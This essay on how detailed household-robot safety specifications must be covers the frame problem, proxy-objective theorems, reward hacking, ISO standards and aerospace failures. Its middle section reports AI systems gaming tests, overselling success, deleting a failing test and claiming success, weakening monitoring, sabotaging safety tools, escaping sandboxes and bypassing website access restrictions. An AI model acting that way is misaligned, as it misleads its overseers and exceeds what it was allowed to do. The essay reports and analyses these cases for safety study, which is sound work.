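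Getting the right conclusions out of defaults turned out to be difficult. A natural idea is to assume as few abnormal changes as possible. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how this can fail, with an example about a gun that somebody loads, leaves for a while and then fires. A kitchen version has the same structure. Someone spills ammonia on the counter, the robot waits, and then it applies bleach. In the expected outcome, the ammonia is still there and the air becomes toxic. But the logic equally permits an outcome in which the ammonia vanishes during the wait and the air stays clean. Each outcome contains one exception to the law of inertia that the other lacks, so minimising exceptions gives no reason to prefer the correct one. Reiter's axioms avoid the difficulty, because waiting is not on the list of things that remove ammonia. (Ammonia left long enough does evaporate, but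 axioms without time cannot express that.)

Even when the logic works, a robot drops a default assumption only if it has information that contradicts it. If the default is that a counter has no ammonia on it, a robot that cannot detect ammonia will apply bleach. It may drop the assumption once its sensors detect the resulting gas, but that is too late to prevent the reaction.

The designer can reverse the default, so that the robot treats every counter as contaminated until it has rinsed it. This takes an extra minute and protects against undetected ammonia. But if the designer reversed every default in the kitchen, the robot would spend all its time looking for dangers, as Weld and Etzioni feared. So someone still has to decide which exceptions are serious enough to check for, and default logic provides no way to decide that.

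### Dennett's three robots

Dennett's essay is best known for a story about a robot called R1, which learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 has the information that the bomb is on the wagon too, but does not work out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along, and the bomb goes off.

The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The next model, R2D1, tags implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room doing nothing, and when the designers shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications and has to put each one on a list.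 It is still outside when the bomb explodes.

R1's failure is a ramification problem, and adding a law that objects on a wagon move with it would fix that. The other two robots can predict the consequences but cannot pick out the one that matters in time. Dennett imagines giving R1D1 the exact probability of every effect of its actions. Among facts such as the 0.7864 probability that the wheels will make a noise, it would still have to find the 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the wagon. Adding rules about relevance to a deductive system doesn't help much because, as the AI researcher Marvin Minsky observed, new axioms can add to what the system can prove but never reduce it.

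Whether every relevant condition and consequence can be written down remains an open question. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) defines the frame problem as explaining how a system without magic can be sensitive to relevance that depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot taking a cup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, the relevant consequence is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant consequence is that the shelf underneath is now exposed. A designer could write rules for each context, but the robot would then have to recognise which context it is in, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that anything could turn out to be relevant to the consequences of an action.

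One reply is that people also miss relevant conditions and consequences. Dennett concedes that people overlook obvious flaws in their plans and get by partly by checking their progress as they go. Fodor answered that pointing to human limits does not explain how people decide what to leave out.

Preventing harm, though, is a narrower problem than the one philosophers pose. R1 needed only a law about wagons and one standing rule, "keep the battery away from the bomb", not a general theory of relevance. Its planner could check that rule against every plan while ignoring the walls and the wheels. Designers can decide in advance that burns, poisoning and falls always matter, and have the robot reason backwards from each to the conditions that would cause it. This removes much of the difficulty for hazards that somebody has named, but it does not help with unnamed hazards or unlisted causes of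 named ones.

Language models make the same kinds of error, even though neural networks don't store their knowledge as axioms. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tested three models on questions about the results of sequences of actions, and found that the mistakes corresponded closely to the frame, ramification and qualification problems. They then gave the models a plain-language description of each action's conditions and effects, and had them update the state of the world after every step. On a set of problems called Grippers, this raised DeepSeek-v3's accuracy at tracking the state from 80% to 100%, but GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at predicting effects fell from 85% to 60%.

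All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The test's limits matter more here, because the researchers could write the complete rules of each problem's small artificial world into the prompt, but no such description exists for a household.

### Counting the combinations

A common argument against complete lists is based on the number of possible combinations. A household with 200 kinds of object has 19,900 possible pairs (200 × 199 ÷ 2) and 1,313,400 possible triples (200 × 199 × 198 ÷ 6), any of which could be a hazard. Bleach and ammonia are dangerous together. So are a pan of oil, a lit burner and a jug of water, because water thrown on burning oil spreads the fire.

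At a minute each, one person could review all the pairs in about eight working weeks and all the triples in about 11 years, which a large company could afford. But objects also have states. A towel can be wet or dry, and a burner can be on, off or still hot. With just five states per object, the number of triples grows to about 164 million, and reviewing them would take nearly 1,400 person-years. This count still leaves out quantities, timing and who is in the room.

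Designers can write rules about categories of objects instead of individual objects. If 30 of the 200 objects are flammable and another 8 give off heat, the single rule "keep flammable things away from heat sources" covers 240 pairs. It also covers a tea towel bought next year, once the robot recognises it as flammable. If designers sort everything into 20 categories, there are only 210 pairs and 1,540 triples of categories, including combinations within a category, and one person could review them all in a working week. Most combinations of household objects are harmless, and many of the dangerous ones involve the same few mechanisms, such as heat or poison. The number of combinations is therefore a weak argument against written rules, but experiments are needed to find out how many real hazards a short set of rules covers.

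Category rules require the right categories. Flour in a bag belongs with the groceries, but a cloud of flour near a flame can explode, so the robot has to classify by state as well as by object. Bleach gives off toxic gas when it meets an acid such as vinegar. A designer who has sorted vinegar only under "food" will have no rule that covers this reaction, even after carefully reviewing the 210 pairs.

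A rule broad enough to cover hundreds of combinations will also cover some that people want. Cooking oil is flammable and a burner is a heat source, so a robot that literally follows the rule about flammable things cannot fry an egg. The designer can exempt oil in a pan, but the exemption should not apply if the pan is overfull, the oil has started to smoke, or a tea towel is hanging over the edge. Categories make the list of combinations manageable, but the list of exceptions is as open-ended as the one for McCarthy's rowboat.

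## What goes wrong when something is left out?

If the list of exceptions never ends, every specification for a household robot will leave something out. The harm an omission does depends partly on how the robot chooses its actions. A robot that always wipes the counter with soapy water needs no rule about the air in the kitchen, because soapy water does not affect the air. Gaps in the specification of conventional software also cause accidents, but usually only when a situation the specification doesn't cover happens to arise.

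Suppose instead that the robot generates 1,000 cleaning plans and carries out the one that gets the counter cleanest in the least time. Only one plan makes the air dangerous, because it uses a strong solvent undiluted and keeps the windows shut. A robot that picked a plan at random would choose it 0.1% of the time. But strong solvent works fast and opening windows takes time, so the dangerous plan may well score highest. If it does, the robot will choose it every time. Searching for the highest score makes the robot more likely to choose a harmful plan whenever the harm comes with a saving that raises the score.

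### A score that counts only cleanliness

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. People care about L attributes of the world, but the robot's proxy objective includes only J of them, where J is less than L. More of any attribute is better, but they all draw on shared resources, so past some point the robot can only raise one by lowering another. The robot changes the world gradually until its proxy score is as high as it can get.

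A kitchen with two attributes is enough to show what happens. Let c be how clean the kitchen is and s how safe its air is. Stronger chemicals clean better but leave worse air, so c and s can add up to 10 at most. The true value to the household is

*ln c + ln s,*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm means that each further unit of cleanliness or safety is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only c.

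| Cleanliness c (the proxy) | Air safety s | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Until the split is even, the household gains from every increase in cleanliness, so an owner who tested the robot only that far would think the score was fine. After that, each increase does more harm than good. Going from 9 to 9.99 makes the kitchen 11% cleaner but lowers the true value from 2.20 to −2.30.

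Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens under quite general conditions. In words, their theorem is:

*Suppose that, for every value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is closed and bounded. Then for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, the robot eventually brings the true value down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.*

The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among all possible states worth at least u. (The set of these states has to be closed and bounded to guarantee that there is one.) Lowering an omitted attribute frees resources, which the robot can use to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A robot that keeps raising its score will therefore end up in a state worth less than u. Zhuang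 and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that harm is not guaranteed without the condition on the set.

The condition roughly means that a world pushed too far in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. It fails if one attribute can fully make up for another. If the true value were c + s, the robot could ruin the air and the total would still be 10. Few people would accept that tradeoff for air, but people might accept a similar one for the order in which the robot cleans two shelves.

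The theorem applies whether a proxy covers 99 attributes out of 100 or only two, so more detail does not guarantee safety if the robot optimises without limit. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the proxy included, the system eventually did more harm than good.

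The harm also depends on how low the omitted attribute can go, so a little detail about that limit helps a lot. If a ventilation system in the example kept s from falling below 4, the robot would stop at c = 6, with a true value of 3.18. That is close to the best possible value, although the score still doesn't include air. Designers with limited time would do well to start with attributes that can become disastrously bad, such as breathable air, and leave tidiness for later, though they still have to know which attributes can become that bad.

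### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that one remedy is to have the robot leave every unmentioned attribute as it was. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. If the kitchen starts at c = 1 and s = 5, four units are available for cleaning that does not affect the air, such as scrubbing. The robot can raise c to 5, which increases the true value from 1.61 to 3.22. But if the kitchen starts at c = 1 and s = 9, the robot can do nothing, even though the owner would gladly accept slightly worse air for a much cleaner kitchen.

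The harder part is getting a robot to preserve things nobody has listed. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints protect only named conditions. Later researchers have tried to penalise changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that doing this reliably will remain difficult.

The other remedy is for a person to keep revising the proxy while the robot works. At each step, the person puts the attributes that currently matter most in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how much an attribute matters by its sensitivity, which is how fast the true value rises as the attribute rises, divided by how fast the attribute uses up resources. In the example, the sensitivities are 1/c for cleanliness and 1/s for air. At the start, with c = 1 and s = 9, they are 1 and 0.11, so a proxy that counts only cleanliness is a good choice. At c = 5 the sensitivities are equal,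 and the owner should switch the robot off.

This remedy also has conditions. The robot must not waste resources, for instance by ruining the air for no gain in cleanliness. If it might, the best result the owner can guarantee is zero gain, by switching the robot off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how often the owner checks, and must not interfere with the owner's ability to change its goal. Finally, the owner must be able to observe the attributes, because an owner who cannot smell the gas will not know that air safety has become the most important one.

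Combining the remedies guarantees that the robot approaches the best possible state, provided that the true value and the constraints are smooth enough. The person then needs to mention only the most and least sensitive attributes at each step. So a short specification can be enough in this model, if somebody who understands the whole situation keeps correcting it.

### Scores that cannot be gamed

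Constant correction is a lot to ask of a household, so it would be useful to know whether some incomplete scores are safe without it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies this question using the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. "Reward hacking" means that a machine raises its score in a way that leaves people worse off. "Specification gaming" is the broader term for any case where a machine satisfies the letter of its specification but defeats the purpose.

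Suppose cleaning each room has a true value of 1 point. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is safe as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no change that raises the proxy score can lower the true one. But if the proxy counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) to cleaning both other rooms (proxy 0, true value 2). Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that omissions are acceptable if, together, they matter less than any single thing the proxy includes.

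They call a plan for choosing actions a policy, and give this definition:

*A proxy and a true score are hackable if there are two policies A and B such that the proxy ranks A above B and the true score ranks B above A. Otherwise they are unhackable.*

If the robot can use any policy, including ones that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true score does, or if one of the two scores gives every policy the same value. A score that never varies can't guide the robot, so in practice the proxy has to reproduce the full true ranking.

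Even the safe proxy for the three rooms fails this test. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, for an average proxy score of 0.5 and an average true value of 1.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, the proxy score rises to 0.6 but the true value drops to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that score close to the maximum, so considering only those policies does not solve the problem.

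Useful unhackable proxies always exist when the robot has a finite set of policies with at least some variety. The three-room robot, which either cleans each room or doesn't, has only eight policies. This favors giving a robot a fixed set of routines, since designers can compare every pair, but generalist robots are attractive because they aren't limited to such a set.

Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only flaw is a low score for some wonderful policy, such as solving climate change, which they note a robot is very unlikely to do while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical test, in which reward hacking occurs if the optimised policy has a lower true value than a baseline such as ordinary human driving. If the baseline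 in the two-attribute kitchen is its starting value of 2.20, the cleanliness score fails this test too, but it would pass with the ventilation system.

Adding detail to a score can also make it worse. Designers often give points for useful intermediate steps, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward of this kind can cause severe misalignment. Suppose a robot gets 100 points for washing the floor and 1 point for each minute it stands ready with a full bucket. Washing the floor uses up the water, and the robot then has to recharge for three hours. It would gain 100 points but miss out on 180, so it scores more by standing still with the bucket.

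### From racing boats to websites

Reward hacking has a long record in experiments. Skalse and colleagues list a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course, and an electronic circuit, designed by simulated evolution, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. In another case, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, and the model trained to score its success from images wrongly counted this as a grasp.

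Such stories do not show how often reward hacking happens. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote imperfect scores for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments of this kind, the true value rose with the imperfect score and then suddenly collapsed, so good early results were poor evidence that the score was safe.

More recent measurements come mostly from software, because AI models now do long programming jobs with little supervision. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to a whole operating system kernel. For each task, an agent had a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Other tests, hidden from the agent, used those features in combination. In a database task, for example, separate visible tests covered joining tables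 and grouping results, and a hidden test did both in one query.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. On tasks of under 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points. On tasks of over 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, so a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that matched the test inputs against a memorised list.

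Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. This is too broad, because an agent can also fail the hidden tests by making mistakes in a difficult program. But the written specification already required the features to work together, and only the visible tests left this out. The agents were trying to pass the visible tests, so a longer written specification would probably not have closed the gap.

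Rates in everyday use appear to be much lower. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used an AI judge to examine 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In a public collection, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling, where the agent gave a false impression of success, and 1.9% contained a severe case of the agent weakening monitoring or review without permission. In sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the rates were 0.1% and zero. In one session, an agent failed to convert a test, deleted it, and then reported that the tests were converted.

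Learning to game one score may also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper by the AI company Anthropic about reward hacking in an experimental model trained on real programming tasks. The model later sabotaged safety tools and cooperated with malicious actors, although nobody had trained it to do either.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs of its own model, Claude, and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. Anthropic later concluded that the models had acted wrongly but had pursued only the hacking tests they were given, and that in some cases they had tried to stop the task. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

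Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less severe cases. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. It had, for example, got around access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders cannot estimate how common they are. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such actions.

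Missing rules explain only some of this behaviour. If a website charges a fee for data, an agent that gets the data without paying has bypassed an existing rule.

### Do more capable machines need more detail?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a more capable robot needs a more detailed specification, because the robot has no information about what people want except the proxy, and greater ability only lets it push the proxy further. In the kitchen example, a weak robot that could not get cleanliness above 7 would leave the household with a true value of 3.04. A stronger robot given the same proxy would bring that value down to −2.30.

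But real machines also get better at understanding what people mean. A modern language model can tell that someone who asks for a clean kitchen does not want toxic air, even if nobody has said so. Lawyers rely on the same ability in people. Nay (2023) notes in *Law Informs Code* that parties to a contract cannot foresee every contingency, and that the law deals with this partly through broad standards, which people can apply to cases nobody wrote down. A machine that could apply such standards well might need fewer rules than a simple one.

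SpecBench provides some evidence for this, as agents running stronger models had smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues think stronger models are better at working out the design that the specification and tests are meant to describe. However, even the strongest models they tested had a gap. Letting agents search for longer did not reliably reduce it, and in several settings the worst cases became more severe.

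An agent may also break a rule it understands. Zhang describes agents that reasoned they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them. When Anthropic edited the transcript of one of its hacking incidents to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Adding another instruction seems unlikely to fix cases like these, since the relevant consideration was already in the model's own reasoning.

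How much detail a robot's rules need depends on how the robot uses what it understands. If it uses its understanding only to raise a fixed score, that score must be more complete as the robot gets more capable. If it treats an instruction as evidence of what its owner wants, it may need shorter instructions, but it has to learn the goals they leave out from another source.

Capable machines also tend to get bigger jobs. In SpecBench, the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. An owner who is happy with how a robot wipes the counter may next ask it to run the kitchen for a month, including buying the food and choosing the cleaning products. The robot could understand its instructions better than a simpler robot and still need more detail, because it makes many more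 decisions that nobody has thought about.

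## How do safety engineers decide that a specification is detailed enough?

Safety engineers add rules to a specification until the remaining risk is low enough to accept, and they record that risk. They do not expect the rules to cover every decision a machine will make. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out this method in ISO/TS 15066 for robots that share a workspace with people. Designers identify the hazards and the tasks, then eliminate each hazard or reduce its risk.

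For a kitchen robot, the hazards might include toxic gas, burns, a fall onto a child, and fingers trapped between the arm and the counter. The engineers estimate each risk by combining how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. Suppose they rate severity from 1 to 4 and likelihood from 1 to 5, and multiply the two. Toxic gas might get 4 × 2 = 8 and a broken plate 1 × 5 = 5, so they deal with the gas first. The scores only rank the hazards, so rating a death 4 and a broken plate 1 doesn't mean the death is exactly four times as bad.

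The engineers then reduce the risks. They prefer to remove the hazard, for instance by supplying the robot with soap and no bleach. If they can't, they guard against it, perhaps with a cupboard latch that the robot can't open. A warning in the manual is the last choice because it works only if someone reads it. After each change they estimate the risks again, since a guard can create a new hazard (a latch can pinch fingers). The risk they finally accept, such as an occasional broken plate, is called the residual risk.

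This lets engineers decide when to stop writing rules, but the result is only as good as their list of hazards. The Korean manufacturers that Lee and colleagues studied had also assessed their risks, but had left out the operator's state and habits.

### How a fence replaces rules

A robot arm behind a fence needs very few rules about people. If the gate opens, the arm stops, and it does not restart until everyone is out. The designer doesn't have to define harm or predict what a visitor might do, but the arm can never hand anything to a person.

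Each step toward working among people adds matters that the rules must cover:

| Arrangement | What the rules must cover |
|---|---|
| Arm behind a fence | Stopping when the gate opens, and restarting |
| Arm that stops when people come near | Also detecting people, their speed and their distance |
| Arm that may touch people | Also limits on force and pressure, and sharp edges |
| Household robot | Also children, pets, food, chemicals and untrained users |

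ISO 10218-2, the main standard for installing industrial robots, is an example of this growth. The contents list of the final draft (ISO, 2024) has extra clauses for robots near people, including how to guide a robot by hand and how to switch it between working alone and working with someone. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* puts the 2025 edition at over 250 pages. That edition limits the force and pressure of contact, and distinguishes clamping a person's hand from pushing an arm aside.

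In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, the robot safety specialist Nelson Shea gives the example of a force-limited robot that handles a knife. The robot is too weak to hurt anyone by itself, but it still needs proper guarding because of the knife. A specification that covers only the arm will miss this hazard, because the danger comes from the task.

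Fencing a robot in is a simple way to limit its operational design domain, much as developers limit driverless cars to certain places, speeds and weather. Abeywickrama and colleagues ask how to specify what a drone should do in situations beyond the limits of its training, and the same question arises at the edge of any domain. Suppose a kitchen robot may work only when no child is in the room. It needs a way to detect a child coming in, and a rule for what to do if it is holding a pan of hot oil, since standing still might be worse than putting the pan down. Limiting the domain greatly reduces the detail needed to specify the robot's behavior within it, but some additional detail is needed for what happens at the boundary.

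Standards also apply only within limited domains. According to ISO (2025), ISO 10218-2 does not apply to household products, and does not cover hazards from processing food, from handling acids or bases, from robots on mobile platforms, or from access by the public. A mobile robot that wipes a family's kitchen with bleach, which is a base, meets four of these five exclusions, and would meet the fifth if it also cooked. Within its scope, the standard covers intended use and misuse that the company installing the robot can reasonably foresee. The standard can be detailed enough at 250 pages in large part because of its exclusions.

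### Calculating a safe distance

One rule for robots near people shows how precise a specification can be when the hazard is physical. The protective separation distance is the shortest distance at which a moving robot can still stop before it touches an approaching person. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the equation then proposed for ISO/TS 15066. With clearer symbols, it is:

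*S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + B + C*

v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the time the system takes to detect the person and signal a stop, t_s is the time the robot takes to stop after that signal, B is the distance the robot travels while stopping, and C is a margin. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds to stop, travelling 0.15 metres.

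- The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it starts to brake.
- It covers another 0.15 metres while braking.

The total is 0.89 metres before margins. The published version of ISO/TS 15066 splits the margin into three parts: how far a person could reach in before detection, the uncertainty in the person's position, and the uncertainty in the robot's position. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* rewrites the published formula in terms of speeds and times, and the same inputs again give (1 + 1.6) × 0.1 + (0.5 + 1.6) × 0.3 = 0.89 metres. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporated the specification's content, including this method.

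Bricher and Müller (2025), who tested deep-learning methods for locating people near a robot, explain that designers assume a default walking speed of 1.6 metres per second if the system cannot measure the person's speed, and 2 metres per second once the distance is under half a metre. If the robot slows to 0.25 metres per second, the most that ISO 10218-2 allows for its "reduced speed" function, and brakes equally hard, the required distance falls to about 0.38 metres even with the higher walking speed. In a kitchen, the gap between two counters may be little more than a metre, so a robot that needed 0.89 metres plus margins would stop nearly every time someone came in.

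A cruder rule, such as "stop if anyone is within three metres", would be at least as safe, but the extra precision lets the robot get more done. Bricher and Müller went further and set a separate distance for each body part, since a forearm can tolerate a harder knock than a face. This cut the time for a test task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They describe the system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

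The equation works only if the robot detects the person. Szabo and colleagues used laser scanners mounted about 0.4 metres above the floor. The scanners ignored any spot where a fixed object stood during setup, so if somebody later moved the object, a person could walk through that spot undetected. In a kitchen, people often move chairs, and a crawling baby might pass under the beam.

Language-model robots currently have a similar gap. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes Gemini Robotics 1.5 models that stop work when they detect a person entering the area, but warns that the feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. In an industrial installation, a protective stop must meet a "performance level", which limits how often it may fail dangerously. DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the other slices should cover.

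### Looking for hazards that nobody has listed

Engineers have two long-established methods for finding hazards systematically, both covered in a software safety guide from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they ask what would happen if each part failed. In a fault tree, they start from an accident and work backward to its causes. The tree for toxic gas in the kitchen would have two branches, "bleach on the counter" and "ammonia on the counter", joined by "and", so preventing either one would be enough to prevent the gas.

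The first method can miss the bleach accident altogether, because nothing has to fail. The sprayer sprays, the arm wipes and the planner follows its plan. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents like this one. It treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For each command in the diagram, they ask about four ways in which it could be unsafe:

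| How a command can be unsafe | "Apply bleach to the counter" |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | Juice from raw chicken stays on the counter |
| The controller gives it | The counter has ammonia on it, and toxic gas forms |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The robot applies bleach before it has finished rinsing |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Bleach runs onto the floor and someone slips |

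Each answer becomes a constraint, such as "do not apply bleach unless the counter is free of ammonia". The analysts then ask how the robot could still break the constraint. The robot's record of the counter might be an hour old, or the owner might have used a different cleaner since then.

Asking the same questions about every command makes it harder to skip a question. But the answers still depend on what the analyst knows, and an analyst who doesn't know that bleach reacts with vinegar may leave that out of the second row. A generalist robot also composes its own plans, so no one can list all its high-level commands in advance. Analysts would have to work with categories such as "apply a cleaning product", and could miss dangers specific to one product.

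A reviewer can find some gaps in a specification without knowing anything about kitchens. In *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues ask whether the specification defines a response to out-of-range values for every input, and whether it defines one for when an expected input does not arrive. A reviewer could apply both questions to a kitchen robot's camera and temperature sensor in an afternoon.

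ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals directly with hazards that arise although nothing has broken. It sorts the situations a machine may meet into four areas, here with kitchen examples:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Wiping a bare counter with soap | Applying bleach to ammonia |
| **Unknown** | A new sponge that nobody tested, and that works fine | A new drain cleaner that nobody tested, and that reacts with bleach |

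Engineers reduce the number of known unsafe situations by changing the design or restricting its use. They reduce the number of unknown ones by searching for them through analysis and trials in varied conditions. The specification is detailed enough when the known unsafe situations carry an acceptable risk and there is good evidence that few unknown ones remain.

The second condition is much harder to judge because engineers cannot count situations they have not thought of. If 100 trial households produce 30 new hazards and the next 100 produce two, the drop is encouraging, but if all 200 were tidy flats without children, it is weak evidence about other kinds of home.

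### What missing requirements have caused

Spacecraft provide unusually good records of omissions, because their builders investigate errors carefully. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined errors that testers found while putting together the software for two space probes. She classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. She sorted the faults into four categories:

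- **Behavioural faults**, where the software did something other than what the requirements called for. These made up 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo.
- **Operating faults**, where a necessary operation was missing, often a check that incoming data were reasonable.
- **Conditional faults**, nearly always a wrong value for a condition or limit. Of all the conditional faults Lutz found, 73% were safety-related.
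- **Interface faults**, where the software interacted wrongly with other parts of the system.

Lutz then traced most interface faults to poor communication between teams. In the other categories, the main cause was that developers had not recognised or understood a requirement, and nearly half of these errors involved a missing requirement. Testers caught all 209 errors before launch, so the study identifies the sources of dangerous errors but doesn't measure how many accidents they cause.

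In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop reviewed 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nearly all in aerospace. Additional code could have prevented the problem in 40% of them, while only 16% were programming errors in the traditional sense. In 85%, the software gave a wrong output rather than none, and a wrong output is harder for a backup system to detect.

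Prokop also judged that in 16% of incidents, nobody could reasonably have known about the problem in advance. So of the roughly 22 incidents with missing code, at least 13 were foreseeable with reasonable effort. These are subjective judgements made with hindsight, but they suggest that more careful specification would prevent many accidents, though a substantial minority would still happen. Prokop doubts that longer requirements are always the best remedy. In 2007, software on F-22 fighters failed when the planes crossed the international date line. A requirement could have mentioned the line, but a realistic test flight might have been more likely to reveal the problem.

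Engineers discover some requirements only after the machine is in use. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied changes that engineers made to the software of seven spacecraft after something went wrong in flight. Most of the changes added a new requirement to handle a rare event or make up for faulty hardware, and few corrected an earlier one. A household robot will probably need such additions more often, since its surroundings are less predictable than a spacecraft's.

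The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent case. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS was meant to push the nose down if the aircraft pitched up too steeply. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. On the second flight, one sensor read about 75 degrees while the other read about 15.

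MCAS did what its specification required, but the specification did not require it to compare the two sensors or limit repeated activation. Boeing added both requirements before the aircraft returned to service. A check that incoming data are reasonable would have caught at least the second sensor's reading. Lutz had often found this kind of check missing 25 years earlier.

Yet Boeing had identified the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake, and had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with the many alarms that a failed sensor also sets off. A kitchen robot's designer could make the same mistake by assuming that any adult would notice a hot pan on the counter, and so rating it as a minor hazard.

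NASA (2024) lists the 737 MAX among significant software failures and accepts that it is very difficult to prove that complex software has no hazardous behaviour. Its rules for crewed spacecraft therefore also require a way to limit the harm when such behaviour occurs. Accident investigators do not always trace a failure back far enough to improve the next specification. Leveson found several reports on spacecraft accidents in which investigators blamed the software but never examined how people had developed it.

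### Are some accidents impossible to foresee?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents nobody foresaw, however careful their designers and operators are. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily observe, and tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

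Perrow argues that adding rules and safety devices can make matters worse because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. MCAS is a fairly good example, since Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle safely.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied with studies of what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These are complex and tightly coupled, but have few serious accidents for the amount of dangerous work they do. The researchers credited constant training, backup for important jobs, open reporting of mistakes, and a habit of letting whoever knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank.

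The disagreement is hard to settle. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so its studies cannot show that the same practices would prevent accidents elsewhere. Perrow claims that accidents are inevitable, not that they are frequent, so a long safe period doesn't refute him. For someone writing a specification, the disagreement matters less than it may seem, because both accounts support measures that don't require anyone to foresee the particular accident.

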